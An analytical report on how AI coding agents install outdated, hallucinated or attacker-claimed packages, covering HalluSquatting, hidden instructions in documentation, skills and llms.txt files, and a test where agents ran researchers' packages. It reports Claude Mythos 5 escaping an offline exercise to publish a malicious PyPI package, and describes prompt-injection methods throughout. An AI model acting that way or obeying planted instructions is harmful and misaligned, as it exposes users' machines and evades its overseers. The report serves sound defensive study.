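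The study also compares how many vulnerable versions each group introduced and removed. Agents introduced 924 and removed 826, a net increase of 98, while humans removed 1,316 more than they introduced. This comparison probably overstates the humans' advantage. Their pull requests averaged almost ten dependency changes each, and the agents' fewer than two, which suggests that many of the human pull requests were maintenance work meant to replace old versions. Singla and colleagues warn that they do not know whether the two groups were doing the same tasks.

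Twist and Zhang studied the same public collection of pull requests and found more favourable results. When agents added a new dependency, they specified a version in 75% of cases, and the most common additions were mostly tools for testing and development. But the two studies differ widely on how often agents add dependencies. Twist and Zhang found 2,128 new dependencies in 26,760 agent pull requests, while Singla and colleagues' figures imply about 24,000 in 33,596. Singla and colleagues covered more languages, but that can hardly explain an elevenfold difference. Twist and Zhang's count for JavaScript and TypeScript looks especially low, at nine pull requests out of 7,480. Their figure of 1.3% for agent pull requests that add a dependency may therefore be far too low.

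Agents also use outdated packages, though how often depends on the tools available. Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, gave two agents 60 programming tasks, three times each, without mentioning any dependency. In the runs where the agent added the expected package, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 chose an outdated version 29% of the time and OpenCode with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 39%. Neither agent did so in npm or PyPI, where install commands look up the newest release. GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated tasks for software projects, has no such command, so the agents wrote version numbers from memory and were out of date every time. For instance, they used version 4 of a component that had reached version 7.

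The npm result rests on only 17 runs, and the study includes no human developers for comparison. It also treats the newest release as the right answer. That is reasonable for avoiding old flaws, but an agent that picks the newest release could install malicious code from an attacker who has just taken over the package's name or its maintainer's account.

In Bagmar and Saraf's experiment, the project's files asked for old versions with published security flaws, and all nine combinations of agent and model installed them in all 270 runs. Claude Opus 4.8, working in Claude Code, named the flaw in 28 of its 30 runs, but only after it had finished installing. A warning at that point still helps if nobody has exploited the flaw yet, but a malicious package may already have run its code.

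None of these studies measured how often agents try to install packages that do not exist, but tests of models alone give a rough idea. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) tested coding models that run on a user's own computer. The 385 runs produced 823 package recommendations. An automated checker flagged 179 (21.7%) as invented, but only about half of those were missing from PyPI. The rest, such as `pil`, a name people use for the image library Pillow, existed but had suspicious details. About 11% of the recommendations were therefore for packages that did not exist, and an agent that only checked whether a name was registered would have accepted the other flagged packages.

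### Text that works as an instruction

An agent can pick a harmful package without inventing anything if somebody tells it to. Prompt injection means planting text in material that an AI system reads, so that the system follows it as an instruction. It works because the model receives its instructions and any fetched material as one stream of text. The agent's software labels these parts, and AI companies train their models to give some of them more authority than others. But the labels are also text in the stream, and the model can fail to treat them as it was trained to.

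Older software often separates commands from data more firmly than language models do. A well-written database program sends its commands through one channel and a customer's name through another, so that no name can act as a command. Nobody has found an equivalent for language models. According to Ars Technica's *Hackers can use 9 of the most popular AI tools* (2026), developers cannot enforce the boundary between trusted and untrusted sources, and have to build guardrails that limit the damage.

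The guardrails do stop crude attempts. In Bagmar and Saraf's tests, one project's error message included an instruction to install a certain package, and every agent refused in every run. Yet most of the same agents accepted an untrusted registry when the project's README or dependency list named it, treating it as a normal part of setup. Bagmar and Saraf also cite work by Qu and others, in which openly malicious instructions never succeeded against strong defences, but the same payload hidden in documentation got through in 11.6% to 33.5% of attempts.

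The AI Now Institute exploited this difference in *Friendly Fire*, a 2026 brief. Its researchers added a hidden harmful program to a copy of geopy, an open-source Python library for looking up places on maps, along with ordinary-looking documentation that presented the program as part of a security check. They then asked Claude Code, in auto mode, and Codex, in auto-review, to test the library's security. Both agents inspected the added files, judged them safe and ran the program without asking for approval. When the researchers asked two of the underlying models whether the code contained prompt injection, the models found none.

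The researchers ran this demonstration on machines they controlled, and it infected nobody. The institute uses it to argue against rushing AI agents into the defence of critical infrastructure, but one staged library can't support so broad a conclusion. It does show that the automatic modes of two leading agents could approve a harmful program even while checking for harmful code. The brief also describes a case where Claude Code did better. The maintainer of jqwik, a testing tool, had added a blunt instruction for agents to delete code. Claude Code detected it and stopped, although some other agents did not.

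Prompt injection has already contributed to a real intrusion, the attack on Cline, which began with an instruction planted in a problem report. An attacker who registers an unclaimed name doesn't need to plant an instruction. The company that wrote the install command may have done so in good faith, so a filter that searches the page for planted instructions won't find any.

### Invented names and agents that act on them

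The first good example of an invented package name reaching agents through their instructions was `react-codeshift`. On 17 October 2025, somebody added 47 AI-written skills to a public GitHub repository. A skill is a text file of instructions for an agent on how to do a particular kind of task. At least two of the skills included an instruction to run `npx react-codeshift`, although nobody had published a package with that name. The name combines those of two real tools, jscodeshift and react-codemod. Other users copied the repository, one of them into more than 30 projects, and somebody translated the file into Japanese. By the time Eriksen registered the name on npm on 14 January 2026, 237 repositories contained it.

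Eriksen's placeholder package did nothing. npm recorded about 74 downloads on the first day, which he attributes to the automated scanners and mirrors that fetch every new package, and then 12 over the next five days. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, he concludes that these 12 came from agents following the skills, because downloads of other unused names he had watched fell to zero after the first day. He may be right, but a download count does not record who or what ran the command, and a download by a curious developer who had read the skill would look the same. The case shows that an invented package name can spread and attract a few installs, though this one harmed nobody.

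In July 2026, Spira, Cohen and colleagues tested what they call HalluSquatting, which uses invented locations instead of invented packages, in *Beware of Agentic Botnets*. A GitHub repository's address combines its owner's name with its own name. People tend to remember only the repository's name, so they ask an agent to "clone librepods" (download the project of that name), and the agent has to supply the owner. When asked directly, six models gave a wrong address in 92.4% of answers for ten popular projects created in 2025, compared with 0.9% for five old and famous projects. Presumably the old addresses were in the models' training data and the models guessed the new ones.

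The most common guess was that the owner's name matched the project's name, and many such names were available. The researchers registered the account `librepods`, put a project of the same name there with planted instructions, and asked coding assistants to clone it, 20 times for each test. They counted an attempt as a success only if the assistant both fetched the wrong project and followed the planted instructions.

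The rate ranged from 20% for one version of Cursor to 65% for Windsurf. The researchers also tested invented skill names on OpenClaw and two similar personal assistants. They succeeded in 40% to 100% of trials, but ran only ten trials per test.

Agents were much more accurate when they searched the web first. In one set of runs with Cursor's command-line agent, 93.4% of the addresses were correct when the agent searched before cloning, and 99.1% were wrong when it did not. Whether it searched depended on the model and the phrasing of the request. Searching did not always help, because one project shared its name with others and several models kept choosing the wrong one.

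In these trials the agents fetched and ran what the researchers had planted, but the researchers had also given the agents their orders. Spira and colleagues told the affected companies before publishing and withheld some details. They did not build the botnet mentioned in their title, a network of hijacked computers under one attacker's control, and the trials cannot show how many strangers would have been caught this way. Some of the models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5, were also well behind the newest ones by then.

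A month later, between 4 and 6 August 2026, an attacker published hundreds of malicious packages on npm, according to *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA* (Loupia, 2026). Paul McCarty of the security group OpenSourceMalware catalogued them, and the group soon counted 788. One of them, `checkout-mobile-bnpl`, posed as a kit for adding payments to a phone app. Its code ran when a program loaded the package, so npm's new block on install scripts did not stop it. The code then downloaded a second program that gave the attacker remote control of a Windows, Mac or Linux machine.

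According to Loupia's headline, the packages exploit AI hallucinations. The original report, OpenSourceMalware's *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages*, has a similar title, but its text says only that the names "appear" to be either ones that AI would invent or random variations on real names. Settling the question would require asking models to suggest packages and checking whether these names came up, but the report describes no such test.

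Dependency confusion is at least as good an explanation. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the campaign may have grown out of an April campaign that used this method with more than 250 packages. It also reports that web addresses in the malware point to Russian financial companies as possible targets. The example package's version number was 35.6.9, which is strangely high for a new package. An attacker needs a high number to outrank a company's private package, but not to exploit a name that a model invents. OpenSourceMalware confirmed that the packages were malicious, but it doesn't identify any victims or any machine where an agent or a person installed one.

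## llms.txt files and the names in them that nobody owned

The instruction files that spread `react-codeshift` were in little-known GitHub repositories. Large companies also publish text for agents, often in a file called llms.txt on their own websites, which agents and their users have more reason to trust. In August 2026, researchers reported that such files on 120 corporate sites named packages or web domains that anyone could register.

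### What an llms.txt file contains

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI company Answer.AI, proposed the llms.txt file in September 2024 as a short guide to a website for language models. In */llms.txt*, Howard (2024) described it as brief background information and guidance, with links to more detailed pages. Ordinary web pages are hard for a model to use because menus, advertisements and program code surround the useful text, and most websites are too big for a model to take in at once.

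The file uses Markdown, a simple way of marking headings and links in plain text, and normally sits at the top level of a website. It must have a title. A summary, some free text and lists of links can follow. An invented file for sax, the XML package, might look like this:

```
# sax

> A package that reads XML in JavaScript programs.

Install it with `npm install sax`.

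## Docs

- [Quick start](/docs/start.md): read a first XML file
- [Reference](/docs/reference.md): every option and event

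## Optional

- [Change history](/docs/changes.md)
```

The line that begins with `>` is the summary. A model can skip the pages under "Optional" if it has little room left. Links can lead to other websites as well as the site's own pages, so the site's owner may not control everything an agent reaches through the file.

The format has no special place for install commands, so an owner can write one into the free text, as in this example, or put it on a linked page. Some sites also publish llms-full.txt, which contains the full text of the linked pages. According to the documentation for *mkdocs-llmstxt 0.5.0*, a tool that generates both files, Howard's guidelines do not spell out this second file, but publishing one is common. For a software product, llms-full.txt may contain the whole manual, including every install command.

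No standards body has adopted the format. specification.website's */llms.txt* calls it a convention and warns against comparing it with robots.txt, the older file that specifies which pages search engines may visit. An llms.txt file neither grants nor blocks access. Howard's second version, published on 10 August 2026, lets a site announce the file through a machine-readable link, so software no longer has to guess where it is. He writes in *The /llms.txt file, v2* that agents' constant use of websites was "largely a prediction" in 2024 and is now routine.

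In May 2026, Google told site owners that they did not need an llms.txt file to appear in AI search results. Within a week, its Chrome team added a check for the file to Lighthouse, a tool that audits web pages, and explained that agents may spend longer crawling a site without one. Linehan (2026), in *We Analyzed 137K Sites*, a study for the search-marketing company Ahrefs, reports that Google's John Mueller reconciled the two positions by saying the file was "not done for search" and calling it a "temporary crutch" for AI coding tools that read developer documentation. These tools can also run install commands.

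### How many sites publish one

Estimates of the share of sites with an llms.txt file range from almost none to about a third, mostly because the studies sampled different kinds of site. The broadest recent count is *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026), for which Common Crawl, an organisation that archives the web, requested the file from a large random sample of the sites it can reach. Linehan sampled Ahrefs customers, who know more about search and technology than most site owners, and she treats her figure as an upper bound.

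Three smaller counts cover technology companies. *Three times as many provider sites serve llms.txt as security.txt* (2026) comes from APIs.io, a directory of companies that let other people's programs connect to their services. webhosting.today (2026) looked at hosting companies, and *What 100 Cybersecurity Vendors Tell AI Agents* (hrbrmstr, 2026) covers security companies.

| Count | Sample | Share with an llms.txt file |
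|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, July 2026 | Random sample of sites it can fetch | 11.7% |
| Linehan, May 2026 | 137,210 domains that use Ahrefs' analytics | 28% |
| *Three times as many provider sites serve llms.txt as security.txt*, November 2026 | 26,886 websites of API providers | 28.2% |
| webhosting.today, June 2026 | 736 hosting companies | 14.9% |
| hrbrmstr, September 2026 | 100 cybersecurity vendors | 34% |

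Common Crawl also cites two much lower figures, about 2% from the Web Almanac for 2025 and less than 0.005% of all websites from the marketing company Sistrix.

Few of these files have anything to do with installing software. Common Crawl read 584,107 of them and found that 68% came from templates. The website builder Wix alone accounted for 41%, while services that specialise in hosting documentation accounted for less than 0.5%. Some of the remaining files also document software, but a random file is more likely to describe a small business than a programming library. The counts of API providers and security vendors are better guides to the risk from install commands than the count of the whole web.

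When Common Crawl requested llms.txt or llms-full.txt and the server reported success, about 40% of the responses were ordinary web pages and nearly 11% were robots.txt files. A scan that counted every successful response would therefore greatly overstate how many sites publish either file.

### How often anyone opens them

In Linehan's study, 97% of the roughly 38,000 domains that published an llms.txt file received no request for it in May 2026, from people or software. The other 1,100 or so received about 22,000 requests in total, many from search-marketing tools and general web crawlers. The Lighthouse check accounted for 22 of those requests.

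Common Crawl cites a study by Semrush, another marketing company, that found no trace of four AI crawlers, including GPTBot and Google-Extended, in two months of records from a single site. Google-Extended could not have appeared in those records because, as Linehan explains, it is a robots.txt setting with no crawler of its own. Search Engine Journal reports that SE Ranking analyzed 300,000 domains and found no connection between having an llms.txt file and how often AI systems cited a site.

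The relevant readers, however, are coding agents rather than crawlers. Crawlers collect pages in advance for a search index or a training set, while a coding agent opens a page for its current task and may then run a command from it. By Linehan's classification, AI agents and the services that support them made 10.5% of the requests, and Claude Code fetched the file more often than any AI search or assistant bot did. She also found that no AI bot requested an llms.txt file from a site that lacked one. Her explanation is that AI tools fetch the file when a link, an index or a user's instruction leads them to it.

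Server logs show only roughly how often agents read these files. Linehan warns that a bot may fetch a file without acting on it, so her figures are an upper limit on use by the tools she could identify. But she could not identify the bots behind about 15% of the requests, and some may have been agents using a standard download program. She also did not count requests for llms-full.txt, and she leaves open whether agents fetch developer documentation more often than other sites. Even a file that goes unopened for a month can cause harm if an agent with permission to run commands then opens it once.

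### Warnings in June 2026

webhosting.today made much the same argument on 22 June 2026, two months before the experiment. It warned that the specification contained no security provisions and that almost nobody was monitoring the files. It acknowledged that crawlers rarely requested them, and replied that an attack needs only "an agent that reads on demand".

The article compared the danger with earlier supply-chain attacks. In June 2024, for example, the domain polyfill.io, from which many websites loaded JavaScript, served malicious code to more than 100,000 sites. The comparison is apt because the affected sites' own pages had not changed, but the address they pointed to now returned harmful code. Claiming a name that nobody owns doesn't require a break-in, unlike other examples in the article, such as the backdoors attackers placed in five WordPress plugins through developers' accounts.

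A week earlier, Linehan had warned that a "stale or compromised file" would mislead every agent that read it. She also thought that "potential bad actors" were already probing the files, because the busiest research bot in her logs was named `prompt-injection-survey/1.0`. The bot probably belongs to a researcher, since its name openly describes its purpose.

Planted instructions are rare in llms.txt files. Common Crawl's search for the most serious kind matched ten files out of 584,107, and only four were genuine. One contained an instruction for the model to become a catgirl, and another contained instructions to bark like a dog and fetch a second file. Common Crawl concluded that technically skilled people had placed all four to make a point. The search used fixed phrases, so it could have missed subtler attempts, and it was not designed to find ordinary install instructions whose package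 or domain no longer belonged to anyone.

### The scan of corporate websites

Alon Hertz and his colleagues looked for this. The press reported their results on 27 August 2026, a day after the research came out, according to Mugglehead's *Faulty website documentation could trick artificial intelligence agents into installing malware*. According to the Ars Technica passage that Schneier quoted, the researchers scanned the websites of defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms.

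三村 (2026) gives the fullest account of the scan in *AIエージェント向け「llms.txt」にサプライチェーンリスク*, on a Japanese security news site. 三村 reports that Hertz began with about 15,000 companies and collected llms.txt files from 6,214 live domains. At most 500 of those companies could have been in the Fortune 500, so the rest must have been contractors, technology firms or other businesses that readers would be less likely to recognise.

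Hertz then looked for packages, domains and subdomains in the files' installation or setup instructions, and counted those that an outsider could acquire. This restriction is sensible because a dead name in an install command determines what code will run, while a dead link in a company's list of press articles is only a nuisance.

Anyone can check most of these names. A registry's website shows whether a package exists, and a public lookup shows whether anyone owns a domain. An unused package name is not always available, though, because npm and PyPI reserve or block some names, as Churilov found. The only conclusive test is to register the name, which the researchers did for a handful.

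The packages belonged to six registries: npm, PyPI, RubyGems, NuGet (for Microsoft's .NET platform), crates.io (for Rust) and Packagist (for PHP). The domains included expired .dev and .io registrations, and abandoned subdomains at Render, Vercel, Fly and Netlify, which host web applications and give customers addresses under their own domains. The researchers described all of these as "free to the first person who clicks 'claim'", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code*.

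The researchers did not name the companies because, according to 三村, the companies were still correcting their files. This protected the companies and their customers, since attackers could have used a public list to find names to register. It also means outsiders cannot check the researchers' list for mistakes, though they can repeat the method.

### Who carried it out

Only Tom's Hardware attributes the work to a named company, Pandex, and it quotes directly from Pandex's account of the research. Ars Technica described Hertz's employer only as "a stealth startup in Israel", and the other reports do not name the company.

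Pandex's products are not public knowledge. The company may intend to sell protection against attacks on coding agents, and a young company gains from publicity even without a product. This is a reason for caution about Hertz's broader claims, but it matters less for the finding that a particular file contained an unregistered name, because the file's owner could quickly confirm it.

### How a name in documentation goes dead

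Documentation can contain a name that nobody owns because the writer got it wrong or because a correct name later lost its owner. TechRadar lists four causes, without ranking them: human error, renamed or abandoned packages, copying mistakes and documentation that an AI system made up. These causes require different precautions.

Some wrong names were never registered. Tom's Hardware gives the example of a writer who puts `pip install wtf-software` in the instructions before the product is released. The company then publishes the package as `wtf-software-beans`, but nobody corrects the instructions, and the original name remains available. A writer can also mistype a name, or give the name of a command instead of the package that contains it, as people did with `huggingface-cli`. The llms.txt file of Clerk, a login service, contained a mistake of this kind that led to real malware.

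Language models can make the same errors when they write documentation. Common Crawl found signs of pasted chatbot text, such as an unfilled "[Insert company name]" placeholder, in 1.43% of the llms.txt files it read. Someone who overlooks such a placeholder is unlikely to have checked whether each package exists. But most of these files were probably not software manuals, so the figure does not show how many of the dead install commands came from a model.

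Other names were correct until a maintainer renamed or deleted the package. The old name may then become available while the instructions still use it. Mugglehead notes that developers sometimes copy documentation containing names that no longer exist, so correcting the original page does not correct the copies. An abandoned name can be more useful to an attacker than a misspelled one, because old projects and tutorials may also refer to it.

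Web domains lapse too. Some installation guides tell users to run `curl <address> | sh`, which downloads a script from a web address and runs it immediately. If the domain in that address has expired, whoever registers it can supply a different script. The same can happen with an abandoned subdomain if the hosting service lets a new customer take it. Neither case involves a package registry, so npm 12's block on install scripts and a registry's removal of malware offer no protection.

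A dead domain can do harm even if the file only links to it for further reading. Whoever registers it could publish installation instructions there, and an agent that followed the link might treat them as part of the company's official documentation.

Companies may fail to notice these errors because few people read the files. Humans made only 4% of the requests in Linehan's study. When an install command from an ordinary documentation page fails, a customer may complain, but an agent that gets the same error may try something else. Software also generates many llms.txt files from other pages and repeats any mistakes those pages contain.

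Common Crawl found an outdated llms.txt file on the website of the fitness company ProForm. The file listed Common Crawl's crawler as blocked as of June 2026, but the site's robots.txt file, which controls access, allowed it. A package name in an llms.txt file can also go out of date, because nothing in the format connects it to the package registry.

### Figures that disagree

News reports give two different totals for the files and two for the problems in them. The figure of 227 install commands comes from *Your supplier's docs now tell your AI what to install* (Heaton, 2026), a technology consultant's blog post.

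| Figure | Where it appears | What it appears to count |
|---|---|---|
| 8,265 | Schneier's quotation from Ars Technica, TechRadar, Mugglehead, Heaton | llms.txt and llms-full.txt files collected |
| 8,565 | 三村, Tom's Hardware | The same collection of files |
| 120 | Schneier's quotation from Ars Technica, TechRadar, Heaton | Files with at least one unclaimed name, each on a different site |
| 227 | Heaton | Install commands in those 120 files |
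| 237 | Tom's Hardware; "more than 237" in 三村 | Unclaimed packages, domains and subdomains in installation or setup steps |

One file can contain several dead names, so 120 affected files are consistent with a total of either 227 or 237 names, about two per file on average.

Both figures could be right if Heaton's 227 counts only install commands and the 237 includes ten other references, such as setup addresses. The difference could also be a misprint, because each pair of conflicting figures differs by a single digit. Heaton cites TechRadar for the scan, but TechRadar does not give the number of commands, so his figure must have come from somewhere else.

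A third possibility is that the researchers updated their results. The smaller totals appear together in Heaton's post, and the larger ones in both 三村 and Tom's Hardware. The ratio of dead references to files is almost the same, at 2.75 per 100 files for the smaller totals and 2.77 for the larger. This is a guess, but an extra 300 files containing about ten more dead references would account for both differences. Tom's Hardware and 三村 also include details of the registries that the Ars Technica passage lacks, which suggests that they worked from the researchers' own text.

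Tom's Hardware describes the 237 more loosely than 三村 does, including packages that have moved elsewhere and references that imply outdated information. An outsider cannot necessarily exploit those. The definition in 三村 fits the experiment better because it requires that a third party could acquire the name.

### What share of files had the problem

The rate is about 1.5% using the smaller total (120 of 8,265 files) and 1.4% using the larger one, so the disagreement hardly affects it. By domain, the rate is about 1.9% (120 of 6,214).

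The reports disagree on what the 6,214 domains are. Ars Technica's wording suggests that they are all the domains the researchers scanned. If each had at most one llms.txt and one llms-full.txt file, the 8,265 files would have to come from at least 4,133 domains. That is two-thirds of the total, about twice the highest adoption rate in any of the other counts. The wording in 三村 suggests that the researchers started with 15,000 companies and found files on 6,214 domains. This reading is more plausible, and it makes 1.9% the share of sites publishing these files that had a problem. The 120 sites with a problem would be about 0.8% of the companies Hertz started with, assuming that each site belonged to a different company.

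The rate would be higher if it covered only files that contain install commands. A defence contractor's llms.txt file, for example, may describe its products and offices but mention no software, so it could not contain a dead package name. Unless the researchers removed them, the total could also include web pages that servers returned in place of a missing file, as often happened to Common Crawl. Counting either kind of file would make 1.5% an underestimate of the risk in software documentation. The true rate would be lower if some of the supposedly available names were in fact blocked or reserved.

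Neither percentage measures how often agents read the files. If the 120 files were requested as rarely as those in Linehan's study, only three or four would receive any request in a given month. A file documenting a popular programming tool would be read far more often, and could expose more companies than the other 119 together. The danger also falls mainly on people outside the company that publishes a dead name, because that company may never run the command, while an agent at one of its customers does.

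There is also no comparable figure for ordinary documentation. The Alibaba README that recommended `huggingface-cli` shows that people also publish dead names in pages written for human readers. If llms-full.txt files copy their text from such pages, correcting only the files would leave the same commands on the pages, where an agent could still find them. A scan of the matching web pages would show whether llms.txt files are unusually error-prone or just easy to collect because their names and locations are predictable.

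## The test packages and the companies whose agents ran them

An unclaimed name does no harm until someone registers it and a machine requests it. Hertz and his colleagues registered a handful of the names from their scan to see whether machines were requesting them. They say the first report came back within four minutes, followed by a few dozen more from large companies and startups. Coding agents had started at least some of the installs.

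### The live test

According to 三村, the researchers took package names, so they apparently did not take any of the expired domains or abandoned subdomains. Tom's Hardware reports that they wrote test packages for Python and for Node, the program that runs JavaScript outside a browser. The names were therefore probably on PyPI and npm, two of the six registries in the scan. The test provides no evidence about commands that download a script from an expired domain.

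A test package is a harmless package that reports to the researchers' server when it is run. 三村 writes that these packages reported only that they had been installed, and that the researchers did not break into anything, leave anything running or steal data. But the researchers would also have needed something to identify the company, if only an internet address, and according to the Ars Technica passage that Schneier quoted, the reports included the process chain, the record of which program started which. A process chain can be sensitive if it includes full commands, because people sometimes type passwords into them. It is unclear from the passage whether the researchers collected full commands or only program names.

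The accounts of the timing are consistent but differ in detail. In 三村's account, which is the most detailed, the first report arrived within four minutes from what Hertz identified as a Fortune 500 company's environment, and a second Fortune 500 company followed within the hour. Tom's Hardware also reports four minutes. Ars Technica wrote that a Fortune 500 company responded "within an hour", which is true of both reports, and TechRadar took its figure from Ars Technica. All of these times originate with Hertz's team, so their agreement does not make them more certain.

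The "few dozen more" in the Ars Technica passage are reports. The number of companies could be well below that, because an agent may run the same command twice, or two developers at the same company may give their agents similar tasks. But the reports may also undercount the installs. A machine would have sent no report if it downloaded a test package without running its code, or if a firewall blocked its connections to unknown servers.

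### How a process chain points to an agent

When one program starts another, the operating system gives the new process a number and records the number of its parent. Code in a package can look up its own parent, then the parent's parent, and so on up to the first process visible to it.

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to connect a program to an invented service called Acme, and the agent runs `npx acme-setup`. The package's code might find this chain, with the oldest program at the top:

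```
Terminal
  zsh
    claude
      zsh -c "npx acme-setup"
        npx
          acme-setup
```

The developer opened a terminal window, where a command interpreter called zsh started Claude Code. Claude Code started a second interpreter to run the install command, that interpreter started npx, and npx started the package. If the developer had typed the command in the terminal, the first zsh would have started npx directly, without `claude` in between.

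The researchers used this method to identify Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Hermes, an agent from the AI developer Nous Research. This is better evidence than Eriksen had for `react-codeshift`, which was only download counts. But the Ars Technica passage does not give the number of reports whose chains included an agent, which could be as few as three.

A chain also doesn't record what the agent had read. The install command could have come from the vendor's llms.txt file, an ordinary documentation page or a copy of either in a repository. The model could have produced the name without reading anything, as models did with `huggingface-cli`. Or a developer could have chosen the package, added it to the project's dependency list and then asked the agent to install everything on the list. Researchers could rule out most of these possibilities by using a package name that appears in only one file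 and that nobody would guess.

The chain also can't show whether the developer approved the command or the agent's settings allowed it automatically. Claude Code users can even type terminal commands directly into its window, and a package the user installed this way would still find `claude` among its ancestors.

The reports also give little indication of what kind of machine an agent ran on. An agent in a disposable virtual machine with internet access and no passwords would send much the same report as one on a laptop full of cloud credentials. A real attack would get a great deal from the laptop but almost nothing from the virtual machine. Some of the Fortune 500 reports may have come from the kind of isolated environment that security teams recommend.

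An agent can also be missing from the chain even though it started the process. If a program in the middle of the chain exits early, the operating system assigns the processes it started to a new parent, and the link to the agent is lost. An agent that sends its commands into a container, a sealed-off environment with its own list of processes, may not appear in the chain either. The affected companies could resolve most of this uncertainty from their agents' session records, which normally show the pages an agent fetched and the commands it requested, but the researchers had no access to those records.

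### The laboratory test

In a separate test in their laboratory, the researchers examined what the agents had read. They used five configurations of leading models and two command-line agent programs, 三村 reports. Even when a task gave only a vendor's name and no link, some agents found the official documentation themselves and installed an unregistered package from it. Nobody can install an unregistered package, so the researchers had either registered the names first or counted attempts.

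In a laboratory, the experimenter can see from the session record where the agent got a package's name. For example, an agent asked to add Acme's login system to an app might search the web for Acme, open its website, follow a link to the documentation and run the first install command it finds. The record shows each of these steps.

The agent in this example may never open an llms.txt file. *What agents actually reach*, a blog post by the company Ora, gives the usual order in which agents reach the parts of a website, counted in turns, or passes through the agent's loop. Agents reached the homepage on turn 1.0, the documentation on turn 1.7, and llms.txt on turn 3.0. They reached llms-full.txt on turn 6.7, but only if another page linked to it. In one run, an agent took 38 steps, including six searches, to find the prices of a single software product.

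An agent may go to llms.txt sooner when it needs technical instructions for installing software than when it is looking up prices. But if Ora's order also holds for installation, an agent will often read the ordinary documentation first and stop there if it finds a usable command. A dead name on that page would then be more dangerous than the same name in llms.txt. The researchers scanned only the files written for language models, so they could have missed the pages that agents use most.

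三村 reports that such installs occurred but gives no success rate. The laboratory test therefore shows that current agents can go from a vendor's name to an unsafe install without help, but not how often they do so or which of the five configurations was the most careful. A high rate would not be surprising, given how readily agents accepted untrusted registries in Bagmar and Saraf's tests.

### An honest instruction that becomes dangerous

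Hertz distinguishes his finding from prompt injection, in which someone plants a malicious instruction. He told Ars Technica that in his case "the instruction itself can be completely benign" and can come from a real company's documentation, according to a passage a reader copied into the comments under Schneier's post. The instruction becomes dangerous later, when the owner abandons the package or domain and someone else claims it.

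A documentation page can become dangerous without changing. Even if a company found every command correct at publication and checked the text weekly for tampering, a command would start installing an attacker's code once the attacker registered the package name it used.

It also makes the agent's behaviour harder to call a mistake. A user who asks for Acme's login system wants the agent to follow Acme's installation instructions, whereas an agent that obeys a hidden sentence in a web page telling it to send files to a stranger acts against its user's wishes. AI companies can train a model to distrust commands in the material it fetches, but an agent that refused every install command in a vendor's documentation would be little use for this work.

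Hertz's description is slightly too narrow. Some of the names in the scan had never belonged to anyone, so instructions that used them were open to misuse from the day they were published, although nobody meant any harm. In every case, the attacker controls the name but someone else wrote the command, as in Birsan's 2021 test on companies' private packages.

The Ars Technica article calls the new weakness broader than prompt injection. It is broader in that an attacker does not need to alter a page or send the agent a message, but it is narrower in other ways. The attacker can use only dead names that already exist, and cannot choose the surrounding instruction or which companies will follow it. The attack also works only if the agent has permission to run terminal commands or package installers, as TechRadar points out.

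### Scanners and the four-minute report

Security companies continually download new packages and check them for malware, and some companies run the code to see what it does. A scanner that runs the code would trigger a test package even if no one had read the documentation.

*When AI doesn't know the target is real*, by McKerchar of the security company Sophos, describes an accident at Anthropic earlier in 2026. The model Claude Mythos 5 was taking part in a hacking exercise that was supposed to have no internet connection, but a configuration error let it reach the real PyPI. It found a document with instructions to install a Python package that did not exist on PyPI, so it registered the name and uploaded a malicious package.

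The package stayed up for about an hour. According to Anthropic, the model published three versions, and 15 outside systems installed the package. The document was part of the exercise, so those systems had presumably never seen the package's name. At least one was a scanner at a company that, according to Anthropic's July report, "routinely installs Python packages and scans them for malware" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

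If a package that nobody wanted could run on 15 systems in an hour, the two reports in the first hour of Hertz's test could have occurred without agents. The speed of the first report is, if anything, a reason to doubt that an agent caused it. If the claimed names drew 40 reports at random times over a week, the chance that the first would arrive within four minutes is less than 2%. If all 40 arrived within a day, the chance is still only about 10%. Scanners tend to produce a very early report followed by a slow trickle, because they react when a package is published. Eriksen's `react-codeshift` downloads followed this pattern.

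Another possible explanation is that a scheduled job had been requesting the missing package every few minutes for months, with nobody reading the error messages, and succeeded as soon as the package appeared. The figure of 40 reports is only a guess at what "a few dozen" means, and the true length of the test could change the odds considerably.

If the researchers relied on internet addresses, they may also have misidentified some of the companies. Amazon, Microsoft and Google's parent company are all in the Fortune 500 and rent out computers to others, so a scanner or a hobbyist's agent on a rented Amazon server would have an address that belongs to Amazon. Hertz's team may well have used better clues, such as the internal names of machines. 三村 carefully attributes the identification to Hertz each time.

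The process chains are the best answer to the objection that scanners, not coding agents, installed the packages. An ordinary scanner starts npm or pip from its own software, so neither Claude nor Codex would appear above the install in the chain. A security company could produce a misleading chain by using a coding agent to examine suspicious packages, but that is an unlikely explanation for three different agents. Scanners could account for the four-minute report and an unknown share of the rest, but probably not for all the installs with an agent in the chain.

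### Unknown totals and unnamed companies

The researchers could count the agents that ran their packages, but not the agents that read the same commands and didn't run them. Some may have stopped after looking up the package and seeing that it was only a few hours old, and others may have asked a person who refused. Forty installs would be far more alarming if 50 agents had read the commands than if 100,000 had. The companies that published the dead names could supply part of this total, since their server logs record how often software fetched the pages.

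No company has publicly confirmed that its machines ran a test package, because the researchers have not named any. Birsan's results were easier to trust on this point because he named his targets and they paid him bug bounties, which they probably wouldn't have done if his code had reached only a scanner. One Fortune 500 company's account of what it found in its own logs would support Hertz's claim more than another dozen anonymous reports.

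No other team appears to have repeated the live test. A repeat would need new package names, since the researchers now hold the ones they used and the vendors have been correcting their files. To fix the main weaknesses of the original, a team could ask a few vendors for permission to place one unguessable package name in llms.txt and a different one on the matching web page, then publish a third package under a name that appears nowhere. Reports from the third package would measure scanner activity, and comparing reports from the first two would show which kind of page agents follow.

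Anthropic, OpenAI and Nous Research did not respond to Ars Technica's requests for comment before publication, and TechRadar's article of 30 August includes no statement from them either. Their silence is weak evidence in either direction, because companies often miss journalists' deadlines. When a customer uses one of their models over the internet, the page text and the requested command both pass through the company's servers. Each company could therefore help by searching for the test packages' names in any records it keeps and is allowed to examine.

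### People copy commands too

A sceptic could accept the experiment's results but question whether the problem is specific to agents, since people have long copied install commands from documentation without checking them, as Eriksen did with `mikro-orm-esm`.

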